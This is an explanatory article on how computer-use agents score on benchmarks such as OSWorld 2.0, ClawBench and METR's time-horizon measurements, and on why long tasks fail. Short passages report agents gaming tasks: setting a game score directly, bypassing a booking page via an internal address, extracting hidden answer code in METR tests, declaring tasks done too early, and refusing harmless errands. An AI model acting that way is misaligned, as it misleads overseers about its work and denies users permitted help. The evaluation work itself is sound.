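| Gemini 3.1 Pro | OpenClaw | 63.3% | 80.6% | 43.1% |

Fu and colleagues conclude that OpenClaw's advantage comes mainly from its recipes. This explains the difference between Claude's results in OpenClaw and AgentS3 well, because OpenClaw leads by about five points on tasks with a recipe and trails by about three on the rest. But it doesn't explain most of Claude's gain over using the screen alone. Without a recipe, Claude solved 45.6% of tasks in OpenClaw and only 16.2% by screen. AgentS3, which has no recipes, accounted for 27.7 points of the 34.5-point improvement. Some of that may come from AgentS3's separate planning and grounding components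 rather than from commands.

GPT-5.4, by contrast, gained almost nothing overall from OpenClaw, and on tasks without a recipe it scored about 12 points lower than it did using the screen alone. Fu and colleagues report that five of the eight models they tried in OpenClaw fell below their screen-only scores on such tasks. But two of the five scored zero on everything because they couldn't produce tool calls in the format OpenClaw needs, and another two were only slightly worse. GPT-5.4 is the only capable model of the five with a large drop.

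The choice of tasks also favours OpenClaw. About 15 of the 25 applications have a matching recipe in its library, and several are little-known command-line tools, such as SongSee, which draws charts of sound files. Someone who mainly uses Pages and Calendar will probably get less help from the recipes. The models tested are no longer the newest, so GPT-6 Astra might do much better in a screen-only test.

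Claude beat GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw partly because it was more consistent. Both models solved more than 80% of tasks at least once in four attempts, but Claude solved 58.6% of tasks all four times, compared with 38.5% for GPT-5.4. Each attempt appears to have used a different one of the task's four versions, since the published percentages all correspond to whole numbers out of 169. If so, the figures reflect how sensitive the models are to wording as well as ordinary variation between runs.

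Fu and colleagues also gave partial scores for the 140 tasks that involve several applications. Working by screen, GPT-5.4 completed 48.6% of these tasks in full and earned a partial score of 64.1%. Partial scores don't always reflect progress, because some checks only confirm that the agent hasn't damaged anything, and an agent that does nothing passes those. The two models that failed every task in OpenClaw still earned 4.9%.

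### Do agents succeed by avoiding the interface?

Steelman Labs' *Computer use is far from solved* (2026) argues that the best agents mostly avoid the interface. Its examples come from OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of long computer tasks. To book a hotel suite, GPT-5.5 read the website's code, found the internal address that receives reservations and sent one there directly. It also combined two images by writing a program instead of using the image editor. Steelman Labs says agents do this because they're poor at clicking, and that clicking would be cheaper and more reliable. The company is developing a model to do the clicking, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

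MacAgentBench supports the claim for Claude and Gemini, which did far better when they could use commands, but not for GPT-5.4, which solved 58.4% of the tasks with only a screen, mouse and keyboard.

Zhou and colleagues tested this more directly. They gave agents the same goals, starting files and final checks, but some could use only the screen and others only a prepared set of commands for each application. The best screen agent, using GPT-5.4, completed 59.1% of tasks, while the best command agent, using the newer GPT-5.5, completed 48.2%. So agents can complete many tasks using only the screen, and a poor set of commands can be worse than the screen.

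The commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions in the final checks. Zhou and colleagues examined 80 command failures and found that missing or faulty commands were the main cause of 93.8% of them. Some failures were subtle. In one design program, adding a sphere creates an object with the internal name "Sphere", which the user can then label "Planet". The command agent used "Planet" for both the label and the internal name, and failed the check.

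After the researchers repaired the commands, success rose to 69.3%. They used the final checks to decide what to repair, so this result shows how well commands could work rather than what ordinary users should expect. Even then, the command agent completed only 35.3% of web tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 88.2% using the screen. Every command agent finished a four-page diagram with labelled shapes and connectors, a task every screen agent failed. The rules barred command agents from writing their own programs, as GPT-5.5 did with the images, so an agent free to combine the screen, commands and its own programs might beat both.

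More detailed instructions made surprisingly little difference to how often the screen agents succeeded. When Zhou and colleagues spelled out the menus and steps for GPT-5.4 on 176 tasks, it finished about a fifth faster, but its success rate rose only from 59.7% to 60.2%. Not knowing the procedure evidently wasn't the main problem. Even with the instructions, the agent had to find each control, keep track of what had changed and complete a long series of actions without a serious mistake.

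The obvious reply to Steelman Labs, that users care about the result and not how the agent got it, seems right for the combined images but less convincing for the hotel. Nobody will mind that the agent never opened the editor if the picture looks as it should. But a reservation sent straight to the internal address could bypass a page that shows the cancellation terms or catches an impossible date, and the user would learn this only when something went wrong.

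In another OSWorld 2.0 task, Claude Opus 4.7 was supposed to play a game but tried to set the score to 150 directly. A check of the score alone might pass this, even though the agent wouldn't have played the game. Judging an agent only by the result is therefore reasonable when the final state contains everything the user wanted, as with a picture or a calendar entry, but not when the user also wanted the steps in between, such as reading the terms before agreeing to them.

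## How often agents complete realistic tasks

By August 2026, the best agents completed nearly 90% of the short tasks in OSWorld, a desktop test on which Anthropic's first agent had scored 14.9%. In OSWorld 2.0, where a typical task takes a person more than an hour and a half, the best agents fully completed fewer than half of the tasks. How well either score predicts an agent's performance on a task like booking a dentist appointment depends on how the researchers built the test and what they counted as success.

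### How a test works

To turn the dentist errand into a test, a researcher would need a copy of a clinic's website, a calendar with some clashes, and an email account with a few old messages from Priya. These usually run on a simulated computer, or virtual machine, as in MacAgentBench. When the agent stops or runs out of steps, a grader decides whether it succeeded.

*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of agents and their tests, describes programs, language models and experts as the usual graders. A program can check that the right appointment is in the clinic's records. Such a check is clear and repeatable, but it covers only the requirements somebody thought to include. If the program never looks at the email, the agent can tell Priya the wrong day and still pass. A language model can judge the email, and one did most of the grading in ShellBench. Experts remain the standard for open-ended professional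 work. In the Remote Labor Index, for example, they decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

### OSWorld

A typical OSWorld task takes a person about two minutes, according to *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), the paper in which XLANG Lab and its collaborators introduced a longer test. A program checks the result, and people score 72.4%.

Agents now score well above their early results. By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a corrected version of the OSWorld test. Yutori's *OSWorld-Verified Leaderboard* (2026), which reproduces the official results, listed Claude Fable 5 at 86.0% on August 7, from a single run. The highest score on the full leaderboard was 90.2%, from an agent by Intelligence Indeed.

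These scores are well above the human one, but the comparison isn't quite fair, because the people took the original test and correcting its faulty tasks would probably have raised their score too. The tasks also rarely involve more than one or two applications. An agent that passes them can probably do useful things like change a setting or fix a spreadsheet, but most office work consists of many such steps that depend on each other.

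### OSWorld 2.0

XLANG Lab released OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026 to test agents on that kind of work. It has 108 tasks, and the median one takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. Claude Opus 4.7, taking one action at a time, averaged 318 tool calls per task, compared with about 30 steps in the original OSWorld.

In one task, the agent must file an expense claim. It reads the company's rules, matches receipts in the user's email with bank charges, and finds missing employee details in an old report. While it works, a new email arrives that changes the claim. The documents also contain an inconsistency that only the user can clear up, so the agent should ask them. A language model with a fixed set of facts plays the user.

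Tasks have about 27 checkpoints on average. Programs check most of them, and language models judge the rest, which make up 11.5% of the total score. Two people completed every task before it entered the set. This shows that the tasks are possible, but not how often an ordinary office worker would pass every checkpoint.

At launch, Claude Opus 4.8 had the best strict score, completing 20.6% of tasks at about $72 per task. GPT-5.5 completed 13.0% at about $26 per task. Their partial scores were much closer, at 54.8% and 49.5%, so Opus was mainly better at finishing tasks it had started.

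Agents completed far fewer of the longer tasks. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 completed between 20% and 24% of the tasks that take people less than 45 minutes. No model in the comparison completed more than 10% of the tasks that take 137 to 163 minutes, and none completed any task longer than that. Of the tasks that a person finishes within half an hour, 44.4% were still hard for agents, meaning that the average partial score was below 30%.

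One reason is timing. A hotel booking page in the test has a pop-up that drifts across the screen. A person closes it without thinking, while an agent clicks where the button was in its last screenshot. The researchers found four other recurring types of failure:

- Agents missed information, especially when it arrived late. In a purchasing task, a chat message changed the rules while the agent was reading another request, and it carried on under the old ones.
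- They didn't understand specialised work well enough. One built a support bracket from an engineering drawing that looked plausible but had the wrong geometry.
- They skipped checks, for example by submitting the expense claim with wrong fields after reading the rules for filling them in.
- They lost details they had read hundreds of steps earlier.

This list comes from reading individual runs, so it describes how agents fail but doesn't measure how much each type of failure matters. The researchers also found that agents spent less than 7% of their effort recovering from mistakes or repairing them. An agent that checked its claim before submitting it would presumably catch some of the wrong fields.

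### Why 72.6% isn't comparable with 20.6%

In September 2026, OpenAI reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra on OSWorld 2.0. This score isn't directly comparable with the best score from less than three months earlier, which was less than a third as high, because the two measure different things. Suppose an agent attempts five tasks, each with ten equally weighted checkpoints, and only three of the tasks work without internet access.

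| Task | Checkpoints passed | Works offline |
|---|---|---|
| Expense claim | 10 of 10 | yes |
| Hotel booking | 9 of 10 | yes |
| Purchase orders | 9 of 10 | yes |
| Visa application | 5 of 10 | no |
| Video edit | 3 of 10 | no |

The agent completed one task of five, for a strict score of 20%. It passed 36 of 50 checkpoints, for a partial score of 72%. On the offline tasks alone, its strict score was 33% and its partial score was 93%. An advertiser could accurately report any of these four scores, which differ only in how tasks are scored and which tasks are counted.

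Astra's 72.6% is a partial score on the offline tasks, while Opus 4.8's 20.6% is a strict score on the full set. The real offline subset might be harder than the full set, rather than easier as in the example, but the scores would still not be comparable. The closest launch figure is Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, but it comes from the full set and an earlier version of the test.

OpenAI's launch table has no strict score for Astra, but results for other systems suggest it could plausibly be anywhere from the high twenties to the low forties. Steel.dev, a site that collects published results, lists an agent called Simular Sai with a partial score of 73.0% and a strict score of 28.25%. For Claude Fable 5.1 the figures are 77.9% and 41.7%, though Anthropic had modified the tasks and the grading. Simular and Anthropic reported their own results, and Simular also helped to create the benchmark.

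The highest strict score so far is 44.3%, which one leaderboard lists for Claude Opus 5. The status of that score is a bit unclear. On September 3, Yutori's *OSWorld 2.0 Leaderboard* (2026) stated that the official table hadn't changed since June 25. The same day, OpenAI wrote that the benchmark's creators had reproduced Claude results on the official leaderboard, and it gave Opus 5 a partial score of 70.2%.

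Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, uses the strict score in its chart. That seems better for an agent that works alone, because a claim with a missing receipt comes back unpaid. A partial score is more informative when somebody checks the work, since that person can attach a missing receipt in two minutes. But they first have to notice it's missing, which may mean going through the whole claim again.

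Speed is a clearer success for Astra. In a simulation of real delays, it took roughly 40 minutes per task, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's time was less than half the median human time on the full set, but some of it went into work that somebody would have to correct, so we can't conclude that Astra does the job twice as fast as a person.

### Errands on live websites

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on real websites, rather than imitations like those in OSWorld 2.0. The 153 tasks, spread across 144 sites, were everyday errands such as buying things, booking appointments and applying for jobs.

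A successful agent would have placed real orders, so the researchers stopped agents at the final step. A person first completed each errand and identified the message that the browser sends to the site at the final click. When an agent's browser sent that message, the researchers' software blocked it and kept a copy, which showed whether the agent had entered the right details. Until then, the agent was using the real sites and faced their defences against automated visitors.

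In April 2026 the best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, completed 33.3% of the errands. Qwen 3.5 completed 26.1% and GPT-5.4 only 6.5%. A person had done all 153 errands, including 68 that no model completed.

Some failures had little to do with intelligence. Sites blocked agents as bots, and some models refused harmless requests. GPT-5.4 stopped too early, after 13 actions on average. Sonnet's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, with a median of 120 browser actions against 64, and many of those actions were retries of the same blocked page.

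Many runs ended on the final confirmation page, with the form filled in but not submitted. ClawBench counts these as failures, which is right if the user wants the agent to work unattended. But developers have good reason to make agents pause before they spend money, and in this test nobody was there to approve the purchase. If a user had been there to press "Confirm" and solve an occasional CAPTCHA, the same models would probably have scored noticeably higher.

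### One person's computer

A useful assistant also needs information about its user. In *MyPCBench*, Jang, Jang and colleagues (2026) set up a computer as if it belonged to Michael Scott, a character from the sitcom *The Office*. It has 2,398 emails, 1,812 bank transactions and accounts on 17 imitation websites. The records are consistent with each other, so a trip to Philadelphia appears in the calendar, the bank account and the chat messages.

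The 184 tasks are adapted from requests by OpenClaw users. In one, the agent sends Pam $100 after checking that she is in Michael's contacts. In another, it works out what he usually tips on food deliveries. A language model grades each run against the task's list of about six or seven criteria.

Claude Opus 4.6 completed 55.4% of the tasks in full and scored 81.8% counting partial credit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 39.1% and GPT-5.5 29.3%. Each model attempted each task only once, so small differences mean little. Opus got 82% of the tasks that involved working out unstated habits, such as the usual tip, right, but there were only 11 of these.

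Tasks that involved many applications were harder. Opus completed 66% of tasks with one application and 36% of those with seven or more. GPT-5.5's completion rate fell to 4.5% in the latter group. The most common failures were declaring the task finished too early and never opening a required application, as an agent would if it booked a dentist appointment without checking the calendar.

Opus 4.6 did far better here than newer models did on OSWorld 2.0, probably because the tasks are much shorter (it averaged 46.5 steps). The absence of real websites also seems to help some models. GPT-5.4 mini completed 19.0% of Michael's tasks, while the full GPT-5.4 completed 6.5% of ClawBench's errands. The tasks differ, but the weaker model would be unlikely to do nearly three times as well unless bot defences and early exits caused a large share of the failures on ClawBench.

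### Professional work

*Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) collects tasks from more than 250 experts, who submitted projects they had already finished in fields from manufacturing to law. One suitable task is to move a running cheetah from one video into another, which means tracking it, cutting it out and matching the colours. Where possible, programs grade the results by comparing them with the expert's own version. Only about a tenth of the 1,490 tasks are public.

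In June 2026 the best combination of model and agent software, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's Codex, completed 24.0% of the public tasks in full. It completed 38.1% of tasks in the easiest of three tiers and none in the hardest. The researchers traced about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or choosing a bad approach, which they blame on a lack of specialist knowledge. This differs from OSWorld 2.0, where agents failed mostly because they lost track of things, but both findings could be true, since a video editor's project requires more expertise than an expense claim.

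OpenAI's newer figures are much higher, at 59.3% for GPT-6 Astra and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5, but they are probably averages that include partial credit. OpenAI doesn't state whether they are averages or strict scores. Claude Fable 5 appears in both sets of results. In June it completed 22.0% of tasks in full, and its average score across the three tiers was about 40%. OpenAI lists it at 48.7%, which is closer to the average. Astra's score therefore shouldn't be read as the share of professional projects it finishes.

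AA-Briefcase, from the testing company Artificial Analysis, is even harder if only tasks that meet every criterion count. Its 91 tasks imitate projects that last several weeks, and the agent has to search thousands of emails, chat threads, meeting transcripts and data files. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, the best model at launch, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of tasks. On 31 tasks, no model met even half the criteria. Weaker models missed relevant files or produced unusable work. Better models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. These errors are arguably more dangerous, because the report looks finished.

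Results on another test, AutomationBench, show that the newest models have improved at this kind of work. Koc and colleagues describe the test as 600 business workflows in 47 simulated applications, with misleading records planted among the real ones. A program checks the final state of the applications. OpenAI reports scores of 41.4% for Astra and 18.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

### What the scores prove

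A recorded failure isn't always the agent's fault. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 failed runs from five older tests and found that 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong. In most of these, the agent had done the task but the grader rejected it. In the others, the task was impossible, such as an OSWorld task that required the battery level of a virtual machine with no battery. The error rate was 17.5% for OSWorld and zero for WorkArena, a test of office software, though each figure comes from a few dozen runs.

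Such errors matter more when scores are low. If 17.5% of Fable 5's failures on OSWorld-Verified were graded wrongly, correcting them would add at most 2.5 points to its score of 86.0%. If 15.3% of failures on OSWorld 2.0 were graded wrongly, correcting them would add up to 12 points to the launch score of 20.6%. The true effect on OSWorld 2.0 may well be smaller, because XLANG Lab looked for correct solutions that its graders rejected.

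Dong and colleagues examined only failures, so their audit can't show how often agents pass when they shouldn't, which would matter more to users. OSWorld 2.0 gives the example of a request for the shortest walking route, where a program that checked only the stops would also accept a driving route.

Language models are unreliable graders in a different way. In ClawBench, the judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the models being tested. It agreed with a human reviewer on 93.5% of its own runs and 85.0% of GPT-5.4's. Of GPT-5.4's 153 runs, the judge passed 10, the reviewer passed 13, and they disagreed about 23. Because 23 is the sum of 10 and 13, the judge must have missed every run the reviewer passed, unless one of the published figures is wrong. The judge's overall score for GPT-5.4 was about right only because nearly all the runs were failures.

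Harnesses also differ in what they let the agent do. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) combines screen control with typed commands on OSWorld 2.0, while the main official results mostly rely on screen control. It uses Qwen3.7-Plus as the agent, as the simulated user, and as the judge of the parts that programs can't check.

If test tasks or their solutions leak, agents can score higher without being more useful. XLANG Lab published all 108 of its tasks with recordings of agents attempting them. Later models may be trained on this material, and an agent with web access might look up a solution during the test. To guard against leaks, Sun and colleagues keep most of their tasks private and plan to rotate them. There is no sign that leaks explain the recent gains on OSWorld 2.0, but they become harder to rule out as the test ages.

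Tests on imitation websites probably overstate agents' performance too, because these sites don't block bots or change their layout overnight. Simulated users may have the same effect. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) cites an experiment in which 451 people took the place of simulated customers. The simulated customers had been more polite and had given more complete information at the start. A real user is more likely to type a vague request, such as "sort out the dentist", and then step away.

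Other design choices make agents score worse on these tests than they would in everyday use. Researchers want tests that today's models fail, since a test that every model passes can't show progress. The hardest tier of Agents' Last Exam consists of tasks on which most agents score zero, so its average is near zero partly because of how the researchers sorted the tasks. OSWorld 2.0 concentrates on known difficulties such as conflicting records. But ClawBench left out some of the hardest errands, including those that need a code sent to the user's phone. None of these tests is a random sample of what people want done, so a score of 33% doesn't mean an agent will fail two thirds of a particular user's errands.

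### How fast the scores go out of date

Low scores on these tests haven't lasted long. The table compares early results with later ones.

| Test | Earlier score | Later score | Same conditions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSWorld | 14.9%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, October 2024 | 86.0%, Claude Fable 5, August 2026 | Nearly; the later score is on the corrected edition |
| OSWorld 2.0, strict | 20.6%, Claude Opus 4.8, June 2026 | 41.7%, Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | No; Anthropic modified tasks and grading |
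| OSWorld 2.0, partial | 65.7%, GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.6%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Yes; both on the offline subset |
| Agents' Last Exam, probably average | 48.7%, Claude Fable 5 | 59.3%, GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Probably; both from OpenAI's table |

The rise in scores on the original OSWorld is too large for corrections or leaks to explain most of it. The evidence for OSWorld 2.0 is weaker because the strict scores come from different versions of the test and the companies reported many of the results themselves. Still, the strict score has probably improved a good deal since June.

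The ClawBench results date from April 2026 and the MyPCBench results from June, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The figure of 33.3% for the share of online errands that agents can do is therefore probably already too low. But the live sites may have improved their bot defences since then, so a stronger model won't necessarily complete many more of the same errands.

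## Why long tasks fail more often

A long task gives an agent more chances to go wrong. The simplest way to calculate the effect is to assume that every step succeeds with the same probability p, regardless of what happened before, and that a single error ruins the task. A task of n steps then succeeds with probability p^n.

On these assumptions, an agent that gets 99% of its steps right would finish a 30-step task, about the length of one in the original OSWorld, 74% of the time. It would finish a 318-step task, the average length for Claude Opus 4.7 in OSWorld 2.0, 4% of the time. To finish the 318-step task half the time, it would have to get about 99.8% of its steps right.

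The same formula can also support optimism. An agent can complete ln(s)/ln(p) steps with probability s, and Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that this number rises steeply as p approaches 1. An agent that succeeds at 99% of steps has an even chance of completing about 69 in a row. At 99.9%, the number is about 693. A gain of less than one percentage point on a test of single steps can therefore make tasks ten times as long feasible.

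### Errors that agents can repair

In a debate in March 2023, the computer scientist Yann LeCun, then at Meta, showed a slide headed "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". An autoregressive model writes one token at a time, each based on the ones before it. LeCun argued that if every token carries a fixed risk of leaving the path to a correct answer, a long answer will almost certainly go wrong.

The formula leaves out agents' ability to notice and repair errors. When GPT-5.4 took five attempts to flip a switch in Reminders, the formula would have counted the task as failed after the first miss. If an agent errs on 1% of its steps but catches and fixes nine in ten of those errors, its effective success rate per step is 99.9%, and it completes a 318-step task 73% of the time instead of 4%.

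Steps also depend on each other, so one failure can make the next more likely. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, clicked the same useless spot more than ten times. If an agent misreads an expense policy at the start, every later step that relies on that reading will be wrong, however carefully the agent fills in the form.

LeCun's conclusion therefore doesn't follow for agents that can check their work. But some errors can't be undone. An agent that opens the wrong menu loses a step or two, but it may not be able to recover a payment sent to the wrong person. Agents also have to look for their errors before they can fix them, and in OSWorld 2.0 they spent little of their effort on recovering from errors.

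### Adding numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested how long models can keep doing something they already know how to do. They gave each model a list that paired five-letter words with whole numbers between -99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task required no planning, and the model could see the list throughout.

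Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Its accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, so assuming a constant p overestimates its chance of finishing a long task without a mistake.

Accuracy might have fallen because the history grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate these causes, the researchers wrote false histories with a chosen share of wrong answers. Even with no wrong answers in the history, the models were less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning. A plausible reason is that training teaches a model to produce the most likely continuation of a text, which after a series of wrong sums is another wrong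 sum.

Larger models lost almost no accuracy from length alone over 100 turns, but their earlier mistakes still made new ones more likely, an effect called self-conditioning. Models that write out their reasoning before answering did much better. Sinha and colleagues found that the reasoning versions of Qwen3 were just as accurate on turn 100 even when every earlier answer was wrong. Most leading agents now use reasoning models, so self-conditioning is probably a smaller problem for them than it was for the models of early 2025.

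The researchers also measured how many numbers a model could look up and add in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. The limit was 2,176 for GPT-5, 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the simple formula, GPT-5's result implies about 99.99% accuracy per addition, far higher than a 318-step task requires. Yet agents newer than GPT-5 still fail most OSWorld 2.0 tasks. Choosing the next action on a changing screen is evidently much harder than adding the next number, and the researchers describe success at their task as necessary but not sufficient for real work.

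### Memory limits and lost instructions

A model can only work from what is in its context window, the limited amount of text and images it can take in at once. After several hundred tool calls, the user's request is a few lines at the start of a very long record.

As the history grows, the model may make poor use of an instruction that is still in it. The experiment with error-free histories is evidence of this, although large models performed well over 100 turns. A hundred short sums take up far less space than 300 screenshots, so that performance may not carry over to computer use.

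The harness can also run out of room for the earlier steps and delete or summarise them. Suppose the user in the dentist errand added, "Don't tell Priya it's a medical appointment." A summary made at step 150 might keep the booking and the email but drop that condition. The agent could then follow the summary perfectly and still tell Priya that the appointment is medical. It would be unlikely to correct the error, because nothing on the screen would look wrong.

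When Sinha and colleagues removed earlier turns from the histories of models that didn't write out their reasoning, self-conditioning weakened. Removing earlier turns is safe when the task needs only a running total from them. On an errand, it might remove the only evidence that a purchase has already gone through, and the agent might buy the item again. A harness can reduce this risk by storing the original request and a list of completed actions separately and showing both to the model at every step.

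### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. Counting steps is awkward because agents take different routes and every retry adds more steps. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time skilled people need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In the paper's data, the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

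To measure an agent's time horizon, METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do most of its tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. Each agent then attempts every task six times, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR fits an S-shaped curve that relates the agent's success rate to the human time. The 50% horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon is the time at which it crosses 80%.

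A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people two hours. Agents are usually several times faster. The parts of a long task depend on each other, so a thousand separate one-hour problems don't add up to a thousand-hour task. When someone debugs a complex system, for example, each fix can reveal a problem that makes sense only in light of what they have already tried.

### Ord's half-life model

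In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested that METR's results could be explained by a constant chance of failure during each minute that the task would take a person. An agent's success rate on a task of length t is then S(t) = 2^(-t/h), where h is its half-life, which is the same as its 50% horizon. This is the p^n formula again, with minutes in place of steps.

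An agent with a half-life of one hour would complete 50% of one-hour tasks, 25% of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks. Each doubling of the length squares the success rate. Ord took this pattern's fit with METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many parts that must all succeed, and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

The formula also gives the horizon for any other success rate. Setting S(t) to 0.8 gives t = 0.32h, so the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The 99% horizon should be about one seventieth of the 50% horizon, so even an agent with a five-hour half-life would be 99% reliable only on tasks of up to about four minutes.

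The table compares the predicted 80% horizons with METR's first published estimates. The figures for o3 and GPT-5 are taken from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), which relayed them on the forum LessWrong.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, measured | Measured 80% ÷ 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min | 0.22 |
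| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 min | 93 min | 27 min | 0.09 |

The prediction is close for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and more than three times too high for Claude Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 could do half of the tasks that take a person nearly five hours, but it was unreliable on many that take half an hour. METR has since enlarged its task set and corrected an error in its method, so the exact ratios may have changed.

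### Uneven difficulty

One likely reason for the gap is that tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent has a half-life of ten hours on half of its tasks and 30 minutes on the other half. Its 50% horizon over the whole set is about 97 minutes, and its 80% horizon is about 20 minutes. The ratio is 0.21, close to o3's, even though the half-life formula holds for every task. This happens because the hard tasks lower the success rate even at short lengths, while the easy ones slow its decline at longer lengths.

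METR's repeated runs support this explanation, because the failures were concentrated in particular tasks, as GPT-6 Astra's were on ShellBench. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Its horizon of 137 minutes therefore doesn't mean it has an even chance of success on each two-hour task. It will consistently succeed or consistently fail on many of them, though the user may not know which to expect.

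OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports a similar pattern in the company's own research work. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of tasks that took two to four hours and 35% of those that took four to eight. If the success rate had a single half-life, doubling the length would have cut it to about 21%. Success also varied widely by type of work, from 79% for monitoring a model's training to 25% for writing code for the software that runs finished models.

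The risk of failure may also fall during a task, which would be another explanation for the table. An agent might be most likely to fail early, by misunderstanding the request, and less likely to fail after that. Ord gave up the constant rate in favour of this view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026). He adopted a formula with a second parameter, k, which equals 1 when the risk is constant and is lower when the risk falls. Estimates of k for agents cluster around 0.6.

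With k at 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 0.15 of the 50% horizon. This fits GPT-5 fairly well, but it still predicts an 80% horizon of about 44 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, compared with the measured 27, and Ord admitted that the model's results puzzled him. For people, k is about 0.37, so their success rate falls more slowly on very long tasks. They may be better at correcting earlier errors, or the human data may mix people of different ability.

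Ord's new reading has a serious problem. A mixture of easy and hard tasks produces the same kind of curve as a risk of failure that falls during each task, as he noted in a footnote to his first paper. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that METR's kind of curve can't distinguish these two explanations, and that even a risk that rises during each task could produce it.

Repeated runs can help explain why long tasks fail more often. If each task has its own constant risk of failure, and the mix of difficulty is the same at every length, two runs of a one-hour task should both succeed as often as a single run of a two-hour task. For all five leading models in METR's older data, Zhao found that the single task that succeeded as often as both one-hour runs together was shorter than two hours, so two-hour tasks failed more often than expected. The risk may rise as a task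 goes on, as it would if errors compounded, or a task that takes a person twice as long may be more than twice as hard for an agent.

In METR's newer data, the result depended on which tasks the analysis included, and neither set showed clear evidence of a falling risk for any model. METR's data can't confirm Zhao's assumptions, and AI assistants did much of the mathematics, so other researchers should check the work. Still, the falling risk that Ord described no longer looks established.

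The dispute matters to anyone who needs an agent to be nearly always right. Ord's newer formula gives a 99% horizon one twentieth as long as METR's curve does, and the data don't show which is correct. METR could measure the 99% horizon directly but would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

### METR's latest figures

METR published its latest results on November 20, 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) tested public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. Faisal (2026), reporting on the update in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, writes that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

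The models did much worse on the open-ended tasks that the update also included. One task was to design new tests of AI systems for METR to use. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In another task, the models were worse than people at grading philosophical arguments.

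METR has been frank about the limits of its measurements, and says in the title of its November update that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". To estimate a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model fails, and it had been running out of such tasks. It estimated a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, but Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, reports a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it," wrote METR's David Rein. By May 2026 METR was warning that its existing tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November update added much longer tasks, but their lengths are estimates, which adds uncertainty.

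Cheating also makes horizons harder to estimate. METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June and caught it exploiting the tests more often than any other public model it had run in the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The model's estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and scored these attempts.

### From software to errands

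METR has measured time horizons mostly on software tasks, and agents have done much worse at operating a computer through its screen. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) reported horizons of 50 to more than 200 minutes for software and reasoning tasks. Horizons for visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter, which means a few minutes at most. METR warned that results for any single benchmark were noisy.

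Agents have improved a great deal at computer use since then, and now score nearly 90% on OSWorld's two-minute tasks. But the gap probably hasn't closed. Claude Opus 4.7 completed fewer than a quarter of the OSWorld 2.0 tasks that take people under 45 minutes, even though METR had already estimated its predecessor's time horizon on software tasks at around 12 hours. The comparison is rough, because OSWorld 2.0 consists of tasks chosen to give agents trouble.

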